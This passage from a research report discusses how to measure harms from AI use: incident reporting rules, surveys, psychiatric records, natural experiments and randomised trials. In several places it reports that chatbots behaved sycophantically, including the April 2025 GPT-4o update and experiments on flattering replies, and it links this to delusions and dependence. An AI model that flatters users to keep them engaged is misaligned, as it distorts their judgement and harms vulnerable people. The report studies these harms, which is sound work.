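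California's law gives outsiders much less information. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a report must contain the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company need not say how many people used the model, how long the fault lasted or how it found the fault. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Members of the public can also submit reports through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

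From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. As of early December 2026, neither this duty nor New York's had begun. Because only a handful of companies are covered, officials may have to remove almost everything of interest to keep any one company from being recognisable. They must also leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or security.

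The first report could easily contain no incidents. That could mean that the year was uneventful, that the definition of an incident excluded what happened, or that companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but concedes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The state now seems to agree, as *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor in November, announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency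 shutdown. The existing definition stays in force until legislators change it.

### The case for and against a wider system

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that a public system for reporting adverse events would find harms that regulators had not thought to list. If the form asks about any serious injury or financial loss connected with an AI system, nobody has to predict how the harm will happen. Companies could also learn from one another's failures and avoid repeating them. Reporting costs less than licensing or inspections because a company does the work only after something has gone wrong. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) cites social media as a warning, because platforms had no duty to monitor harms and governments knew little about them until a crisis.

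The objections come mostly from experience with existing systems. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance was low even when reporting reactions to vaccines was mandatory. Someone also has to read the reports. They put the cost of administering a new federal system for reporting cyberattacks in the billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be larger. Broad criteria can also make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. For these reasons, both Bommasani and colleagues and Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring developers to report a tightly defined set of severe events, while accepting voluntary reports from users. They would then widen the criteria as officials learn.

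Arnold and Llerena think existing laws are too narrow. If companies have to report only disasters, governments learn little that they would not have read in the newspapers. Arnold and Llerena would require brief notices for a wide range of failures and detailed reports for the most serious. This is compatible with starting small, if that can mean short forms as well as a short list of events. It also suits a regulator who does not yet know which failures matter, because officials can ask for more detail only about events they have heard of.

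Requiring companies to report what they find can also discourage them from looking. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum standards for companies' own risk assessments, and would sometimes let companies submit anonymised, combined reports so that careful ones do not suffer for finding more. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could be exempt from some mandatory reporting if it tested its model thoroughly before release and published a summary. That would weaken reporting where it is most needed, because testing can miss harms, as it did with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which had good test results before release.

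Gailmard and colleagues would also use existing reporting channels for AI where possible, so that a hospital reports a faulty diagnostic program to the FDA and a pilot reports a faulty autopilot to the aviation system. This avoids building a new agency, but no existing channel obviously covers general chatbots, since a conversation that ends in a suicide is neither a device malfunction nor a cyberattack.

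None of these proposals would produce an incident rate unless companies also had to report how much people use their products. California already requires this of driverless-car companies. A comparable rule for chatbots would require each company to report its monthly users and conversations, by model and age group, on the same schedule as its incidents.

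## Comparisons of users and non-users in the population

Even if companies reported every incident and every hour of use, a regulator would not know how many of the people harmed would have been harmed anyway. To estimate that, researchers compare people who use AI often with people who use it rarely or never. People choose how much to use AI, so researchers have to make the groups comparable after the fact. One-time surveys do this least well. Studies that follow people over months do better, and the strongest comparisons come from events such as bans and outages, which change people's use whether or not they want to change it.

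### One-time surveys

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 adults in the spring of 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. About 10% of participants used AI every day, and 32.0% of these users scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of the other participants.

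Daily users also tended to be younger, richer and better educated. The researchers adjusted for these differences, along with gender, race and whether people lived in a city. After adjustment, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62), and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). Also adjusting for social media use made no difference. The link appeared for personal use but not for work or school.

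The researchers could not rule out an effect of earlier psychiatric diagnoses and describe their results as "equally consistent" with depression leading people to use AI more.

Some surveys define chatbot use in a way that partly builds in a correlation with poor mental health. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that "problematic" chatbot use correlates with mental health symptoms. But the signs of problematic use include emotional dependency and withdrawal. People who were already distressed might report these more readily, so some correlation could appear even if the chatbot had no effect.

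### An emulated trial of AI use and depression

Researchers who follow the same people over time can measure AI use first and symptoms later, as Folk and Dunn did with loneliness. Such a study can still make AI look safer than it is if it counts as users only people who kept using AI throughout, because that leaves out anyone who felt worse and quit. Target trial emulation helps prevent such errors. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who could join, what each group would do and when follow-up would begin. They then imitate each part with the data they have.

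In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues applied this method to earlier data from the same kind of survey.

| | Ideal trial | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A random sample of US adults | 19,099 people aged 18 or over who had opted in to online surveys |
| Frequent use | Assigned by chance | Reported use of generative AI several times a week or more (2,862 people, or 15.0%) |
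| Comparison group | Assigned to use AI less or not at all | Reported less frequent use or none |
| Making the groups alike | Randomisation | Weighting |
| Follow-up | Everyone | 3,109 people (16.3%), with three survey waves between 18 June 2024 and 8 January 2025 |
| Main outcome | PHQ-9 score | PHQ-9 score |

The main analysis weighted some participants more than others. Weighting can make frequent users resemble the comparison group, and people who returned resemble those who did not, but only on characteristics that the survey recorded.

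The estimated effect of frequent use was −0.18 points on the PHQ-9, slightly in the users' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59 (p = 0.65). Other definitions of the outcome gave no significant effect either. The gap of about one point in the one-time survey is outside this interval, which suggests that AI did not cause all of it. But the two studies defined heavy use differently, and an effect confined to daily users would look smaller in a group that also included people who used AI a few times a week.

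### Harms that the emulated trial could have missed

The average effect can be near zero even if frequent use seriously harms a small group. Suppose it raised the scores of 5% of frequent users by 10 points, enough to take a person from no symptoms to moderate depression, and left everyone else unchanged. The average would rise by 0.5 points and still be within the interval. If it harmed only 1% this badly, the average would rise by 0.1 points, but 1% of 100 million frequent users is a million people.

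Perlis and colleagues looked for vulnerable groups using generalised causal forests, a machine-learning method for finding groups in which an effect is larger or smaller. They found no significant variation (p = 0.81). But if frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 470 of them took part in the follow-up, and a vulnerable group making up 1% of those would be about five people. The method also can't identify a group by a characteristic that the survey didn't ask about. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out "substantial effects in a very small subset of individuals", as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*.

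Another weakness is that more than four-fifths of the participants did not come back, and those who had become severely depressed may have been among the least likely to return. Frequent users may also have had unrecorded advantages, such as more secure jobs, that offset some of the harm from AI.

The study combined very different activities, from writing work emails to confiding in a chatbot. Combining activities can produce an overall figure near zero even when some are linked to better outcomes and others to worse ones. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between overall frequency of AI use and depressive symptoms, but students who used AI to search for information or translate had fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship, writing or programming had more. These associations were small and came from a one-time survey, so they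 don't establish that the activities changed students' symptoms.

The emulated trial also ended before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and its follow-up lasted less than seven months. It measured depression but not delusions or dependence on a chatbot. Like any comparison of users with non-users, it would miss harm from ambient exposure that reached both groups equally. Perlis and colleagues conclude that AI use is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms in most American adults. That conclusion is reasonable for the period they studied, but it offers little reassurance to families worried about a relative who talks to a chatbot for hours a day.

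### Mentions of chatbots in psychiatric records

Vulnerable people are easier to find in psychiatric hospitals than in a general survey. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten alternative spellings of each. The search covered about 10.7 million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025, and found 181 matching notes on 126 patients. Two researchers independently read each match and settled disagreements by discussion.

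They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 cases), suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Notes about 32 patients described apparently constructive uses, such as learning about an illness or easing loneliness.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this is not the rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search missed patients who did not mention using one or whose doctor did not write it down. Many of the 54,000 may never have used a chatbot, and those patients don't belong in the denominator. Dividing 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots gives 30%, which probably overstates the share of users harmed, because staff have more reason to record chatbot use when it seems to be part of the problem. Some of the 38 might also have deteriorated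 in the same way without a chatbot.

The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over time, but so did use of chatbots and staff awareness of them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, attributes part of the rise to awareness. He also thinks that the cases found are "the tip of the iceberg" and that patients with severe mental illness should be cautious about chatbots. The cases support his advice, since a patient loses little by being cautious, but the search can't show how many more cases there are.

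*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* used a similar keyword search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Three raters read the notes of 73 patients who had psychosis and a relevant mention of AI. They classified 28 patients as having AI psychosis. Another 17 used AI in a way that seemed neutral, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. AI may only have supplied the subject of the delusions in that last group, so a mention of AI in a psychotic patient's notes is weak evidence that AI caused anything.

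In 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, the raters thought AI had mainly amplified existing ideas. Seventeen of the patients were in their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the other groups. That could mean people are most vulnerable early in the illness, but doctors may also ask more questions about a first episode. Most cases dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers link this to that model's sycophancy. But more than half of the period they searched came after the release, so most cases would have dated from then even at a steady rate.

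South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes plans for another search of this kind, which will have the same problem unless staff ask every patient about chatbots. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford are instead turning to patients' chat logs. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the researcher Sarma calls the link between chatbots and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem. Dated logs could show whether delusions appeared before or after heavy use began.

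### Endoscopists before and after AI

Hospitals usually know when they introduced an AI system, so researchers can compare the same doctors' work before and after. The best-known example is colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors who get used to this help may find fewer growths without it, an effect called deskilling.

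*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in 2025, of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies performed without AI. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

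A fall of this size would matter to patients, because missed adenomas can become cancers. But the researchers had no comparison group of hospitals that hadn't introduced AI, so they could not tell how detection would have changed over the same months without it. The review lists a trend over time, seasonal variation and a change in the kinds of patients as other possible explanations.

A later Norwegian study gives some idea of how much the mix of patients would have had to change to lower detection by six percentage points. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) recorded why each patient had come. Doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in about 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, compared with 30% of patients with symptoms. At those rates, the share of surveillance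 patients would have had to drop by about 22 percentage points. That would be a large shift for a clinic in a few months, though the comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths.

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
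|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group became significantly worse after losing the AI. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval on the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a drop of about five percentage points, so the result does not contradict the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. Both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill among experienced doctors, and with much of the Polish drop having another cause.

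### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group that never received AI would have shown how much detection changed for other reasons. Suppose that detection at similar Polish hospitals without AI had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same months. Half of the six-point fall would then have happened anyway. Difference-in-differences makes this subtraction:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

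In the example, this is (22.4 − 28.4) − (25 − 28), or −3 percentage points. The two groups do not have to start at the same level, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI both groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount. If the exposed group was already declining faster, the estimate wrongly includes the extra decline as an effect of AI.

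This assumption can fail for companion chatbots. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 users of the companion app Replika by searching Reddit posts for phrases such as "my Replika". They compared each user's posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum with those of three other groups, who posted about chatbots like ChatGPT, about voice assistants or about neither. To make the groups more alike, they matched people on a propensity score, a person's estimated probability of being in the Replika group given their earlier characteristics.

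After Replika users joined the forums, their writing about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to the comparison groups. They also expressed more grief and focused more on other people. In one post paraphrased in the paper, a person who had been losing friends asks whether Replika could help with loneliness. That person's posts might have become lonelier even without the app. The researchers also treated the first forum post as the start of exposure, but some people may have been using Replika for months by then. In 18 interviews, users described both emotional support and a risk of withdrawing from other people. Overall, the results are a reason for concern, but they don't measure how much harm Replika does.

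### Staggered adoption in Chinese schools

Parallel trends are easier to check when researchers have many measurements from before people began using AI. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China, using up to 30 months of monthly exam results. Almost none used generative AI at the start, and about 80% did by June 2025. Students began using it at different times, which the researchers learned from a survey at the end.

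Strömberg and colleagues grouped students by the month they started using AI. They compared each group's change in scores since the month before adoption with the change among students who never adopted AI. Older methods can also compare later adopters with earlier ones, which would distort the result here because the early adopters' scores were still falling.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting AI |
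|---|---|
| Homework scores, after 6–10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment, after 6–10 months | −19 minutes |
| Monthly closed-book exams, after 6–10 months | −20% |
| High-school entrance exam, after two years or more | −24% |
| College entrance exam, after two years or more | −18% |

About 81% of the users finished homework unusually quickly and scored well on it, which suggests that AI was doing the work. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had only a small loss in exam performance.

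The evidence for parallel trends is unusually good. Before adoption, future users' exam scores differed from never-users' by only about 0.2% and moved in the same way. The researchers also looked for interference between students. Never-users' scores were not significantly related to the share of their classmates using AI. Scores on county-wide exams, which teachers could not make easier for their own classes, fell by a similar amount, about 23%.

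Even when trends match before adoption, something else may change at the same time as adoption. A student who lost interest in school might have stopped studying and started using AI in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls of more than 20% over six months were extremely rare among students not using AI, with only five cases. Students who lost interest might all have turned to AI, but this is unlikely to explain the early years, when few students used it and large falls were still rare.

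A more serious problem is that students may have misremembered when they started using AI. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for their AI tools, but the researchers could not confirm that they did so. Students whose grades fell might later have dated their AI use to the start of the fall, which would make the drop at that point look sharper than it was. The estimated loss in monthly exams is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, or about half that when measured against the wider spread within single subjects. In percentage terms, however, it is similar to the 17% fall in maths scores in a randomised experiment in Turkey.

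*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses, so it does not rely on students' choices or memories. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some courses had assignments that AI could easily do, and others did not. The study compares how outcomes changed in the two groups after that date. But teachers also changed their rules and grading in response to AI, so it measures the combined effect of the technology and the university's reaction to it.

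### Bans and outages

On 31 March 2023, Italy's government banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked access from the country. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban as a natural experiment on software developers, comparing their weekly activity in Italy with activity in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. Italian developers had not chosen to stop using ChatGPT, so their motivation or mental health could not explain when they lost access.

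Many people in Italy, however, kept using ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) examined Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location. Compared with an estimate of what would have happened without the ban, these searches jumped on the first working day after it and subsided over three days. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but short-lived fall in output and attributed the recovery to people finding ways around the block.

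A ban's effect is harder to detect when some users get around the ban. If 10% of a country's population used a chatbot and half of them got around a ban, only 5% of the population would lose access. If each of those people's depression scores changed by 10 points, the national average would change by half a point.

People may also switch to another product. After the AI well-being tool Ash left the market, *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* asked people where they sought support. Of those who named general-purpose AI, 79% used it for support at least weekly, and 32% called it their main source. Comparing people before and after Ash's withdrawal would therefore partly compare one chatbot with another.

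Outages are harder for users to plan around. *Generative AI and the stock market*, from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, describes a study of eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average, according to Singapore Management University, where the researchers worked. They checked news reports for other services that failed at the same time. They also found that trading fell more for companies that had just released news, as one would expect if investors had been using ChatGPT to interpret it.

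Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares trading in each stock during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day on the five trading days before each outage. This controls for lasting differences between companies and the usual pattern of the trading day, but not for anything unusual about the day of the outage. For instance, heavy demand can cause an outage and might coincide with important news.

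These outages give good evidence that people were relying on ChatGPT at work. They are much less useful for studying mental health, because they last only hours. A long regional ban that people could not easily evade would be more informative, provided researchers had measured mental health there and in similar regions beforehand.

### Two checks for hidden confounding

Without a natural experiment, researchers can still test whether an unrecorded difference between users and non-users might explain their results. One way is to examine a negative control, an outcome that AI could not have affected but that the suspected difference could. If AI appears to affect that outcome too, something other than AI is probably influencing the results.

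*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used this idea with 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online system for learning mathematics. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems whose text they could paste into a chatbot. In a separate set of 12.2 million response times from placement tests, the decline was absent when students were supervised. If students had simply become faster or more careless, their supervised times should have fallen too. Students may take a supervised test more seriously than homework, so this check alone does not rule out a loss of motivation.

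Strömberg and colleagues made a similar check with an exam from June 2022, before the students had access to generative AI. Students who later used it had done as well as those who never did. Studies of deskilling could check how often doctors reach the far end of the bowel. The endoscopists in Norway were told to switch the AI on only while withdrawing the camera from that point, so a fall in this rate would suggest that something other than reliance on AI had changed.

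The other check, the E-value, measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain away a result. Suppose that a hidden trait is x times as common among users as among non-users, and that it multiplies the risk of harm by x. The largest risk ratio it could produce without any effect of AI is x²/(2x − 1). Setting this equal to the observed risk ratio, RR, and solving for x gives

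E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the earlier example of a harmless chatbot, heavy users were 1.76 times as likely to be depressed. The E-value is 1.76 + √(1.76 × 0.76), or about 2.9. Loneliness was about six times as common among heavy users and quadrupled the risk of depression, so it was strong enough to account for the whole gap. A confounder whose association with either heavy use or depression is below 2.9 can still explain the result if its other association is far enough above 2.9.

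The one-time survey by Perlis and colleagues found 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression among daily AI users. Because depression was common in the survey, this corresponds to a risk ratio of only about 1.2 and an E-value of about 1.7. A history of depression could easily make present depression 1.7 times as likely. If such a history were also 1.7 times as common among daily users, after adjustment for age, income and education, it could explain the entire association.

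The E-value does not show whether such a confounder exists, and several weak confounders can together bias the result as much as one strong one. It also addresses only confounding, so a large E-value does not rule out that depression led people to use AI, or that the people who became most unwell stopped answering the survey.

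## Randomised experiments on products already in use

The surest protection against hidden confounding is to let chance decide who uses a product. If a researcher tosses a coin for each of 10,000 people, the two groups will be about equally lonely, ambitious and ill, and similar in ways nobody thought to measure. After release, researchers can still randomly choose who gets a new version, who gets it later, whom to pay to stop using the product or whom to encourage to start.

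### Ways to restore a control group

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each account to the old or new version of a product, usually for a few days or weeks. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, describes this as the industry's standard way to catch bad updates. A company launches a change only if the metrics it has chosen improve, and those metrics usually measure whether users come back. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, in September 2025.

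An A/B test gives good evidence only about what the company measures, which for the GPT-4o update was approval and return visits. A short test can be misleading even about approval. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk repeatedly to either a warm chatbot that sought a relationship or a cold one that avoided it. After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points.

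A company can detect slower effects with a holdback group, for example by keeping 1% of users on the old version for six months after everyone else has moved on. A holdback group can also reveal harm that builds up over many updates. Suppose a company releases ten updates, and each raises the share of users who are dependent on the chatbot by 0.1 percentage points. A/B tests comparing each version with the one before might all fail to detect the increase, but the share would be one percentage point lower among users held back from all ten updates. The company would have to keep an old model running, though, and people in the holdback group would go without the improvements.

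No AI provider appears to have published a long-term holdback study of its users' well-being. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which lasted four weeks and assigned a chatbot to every group.

A staggered rollout is easier for a company to accept because everyone gets the product eventually. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to all its users in about a day. If it had instead added a randomly chosen eighth of users each week, the last eighth would have served as controls for seven weeks. Users noticed the flattery within days, so most people would never have received the update. The order has to be random, because a company that starts with its paying subscribers will be comparing them with free users. The method can't measure effects that take longer to appear than the rollout lasts.

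Outside researchers can't control a rollout, but they can encourage a random half of a group to use a product, for example with a free subscription. Some people will ignore the offer, and some of those who don't receive it will use the product anyway. The estimate allows for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use:

effect of use = (average outcome if encouraged − average outcome if not) / (share using if encouraged − share using if not)

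Suppose 50% of the encouraged group and 30% of the other group use a chatbot, and the groups' average loneliness scores are 42 and 41 respectively. The encouragement changed the behaviour of only one person in five, so those people must account for the whole one-point difference between the groups. The estimated effect on them is (42 − 41)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 5 points.

The calculation assumes that the offer affects loneliness only through chatbot use and doesn't discourage anyone from using the chatbot. The answer applies only to people who use the chatbot because of the offer, so it doesn't cover the heaviest users, who would have used it anyway.

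No encouragement trials of general-purpose chatbots seem to have been published. The closest examples are trials that give people an app and include everyone who received it in the analysis, however much they used it. This approach, called intention-to-treat analysis, measures the effect of being given the product. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app called Flourish, used it and found a small increase in calmness and no significant effect on negative feelings.

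### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also pay existing users to stop using a product. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked a randomly chosen 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

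Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The two-week group also saw more people in person. Among the 442 people who answered a further survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

This result is surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. In the two-week group, about 8% of those who described changes in their social lives mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI. Practical use of a chatbot may therefore replace some human contact.

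The effect is small and uncertain, though. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 standard deviations. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the experiment, 81% had followed the rules. Dividing the estimated effect by 0.81, as in an encouragement trial, raises its size from 0.10 to 0.12 standard deviations. This assumes that people who broke the rules got no benefit from abstaining part of the time.

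Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. The control group abstained for a day partly to reduce this problem. More of the control group dropped out (26%, against 14%), perhaps because their bonus was only $5.71 instead of $80. The estimates were similar after adjusting for dropouts. Everyone had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably missed people who felt unable to do without it. Like any study of abstention, it measured the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of having started.

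### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

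The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, at the same level of daily use. But the voices led people to use the chatbot for longer, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore a keener user than most of the text group, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for six minutes was typical. Comparing people with equal use means comparing different kinds of people, which partly undoes the randomisation. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

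The trial's best-known finding is that the heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable. This finding has the same weakness as the surveys of users and non-users, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavier use.

According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the trial was meant to find out how particular features and types of use affect people. It does not establish whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that because every participant had a chatbot, holidays or the change of season could explain this. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

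Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran a larger trial of a similar length. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one of five versions of an open-weight model, ranging from very cold to very warm, to talk with briefly every weekday. They varied the warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. After four weeks, they found no difference in emotional health between people who used warm versions and people who used cold ones, and the confidence interval ruled out an average effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations.

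People given a warm version of the chatbot felt sadder when conversations ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, than people given a cold one. The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which may be an early sign of dependence but is not a diagnosis. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. Like Fang and colleagues, the researchers compared kinds of chatbot. One group talked to the chatbot only once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

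### Sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study of sycophancy, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

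| | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying stated source | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right, sycophantic against non-sycophantic | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that AI had, although AI wrote all of them. Participants trusted the reply more when told it came from a person, but sycophancy affected their judgements of the dispute about equally under either label. This makes it less likely that beliefs about AI produced the result. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who got a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got a sycophantic one.

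Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so they can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people self-righteous and how much from criticism making them contrite. A neutral reply would be hard to design, since participants often read responses meant to be neutral as approval. The experiments also recorded only what people said soon after a single exchange, so it is unknown whether anyone's relationship suffered.

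A follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses the short duration. It reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users of sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

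### Therabot against a waiting list

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder for a trial of the chatbot Therabot. They randomly assigned people to the chatbot or a waiting list, according to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from C4TBH, a research centre at Dartmouth College. For four weeks, the chatbot group received daily prompts to use Therabot. They could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

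The next table shows the average change in scores on the PHQ-9, the 27-point depression questionnaire used in the surveys of AI users. The figures come from National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

People on the waiting list improved too. Without them for comparison, the researchers might have attributed a 6.1-point fall after four weeks to Therabot, but the trial supports attributing only 3.5 points to it. Only seven people withdrew, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the difference.

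Because the control group was on a waiting list, the trial doesn't show how Therabot compares with other kinds of help. C4TBH calls for a trial in which the control group also gets some kind of help. The trial was also too small to rule out serious but uncommon harm. Even if none of the roughly 105 Therabot users had suffered such a harm, the true rate could have been almost 3%, by the rule of three.

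In a trial reported in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to read doctors' descriptions of symptoms and decide what was wrong and whether to seek care. Some used a chatbot, while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbot users made no better decisions than the control group. The trial tested a choice people face at home, but the participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might ask different questions.

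### Why trials rarely settle rare harms

All of these trials measured common outcomes, such as loneliness or willingness to apologise. They were far too small to detect rare ones. Suppose that a serious harm, such as a first psychotic episode, affects 1 in 10,000 people over the period of a trial, and that a chatbot doubles the risk to 2 in 10,000. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

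where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the usual significance level. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The answer is about 235,000 people per group.

| Risk without the product | Risk with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
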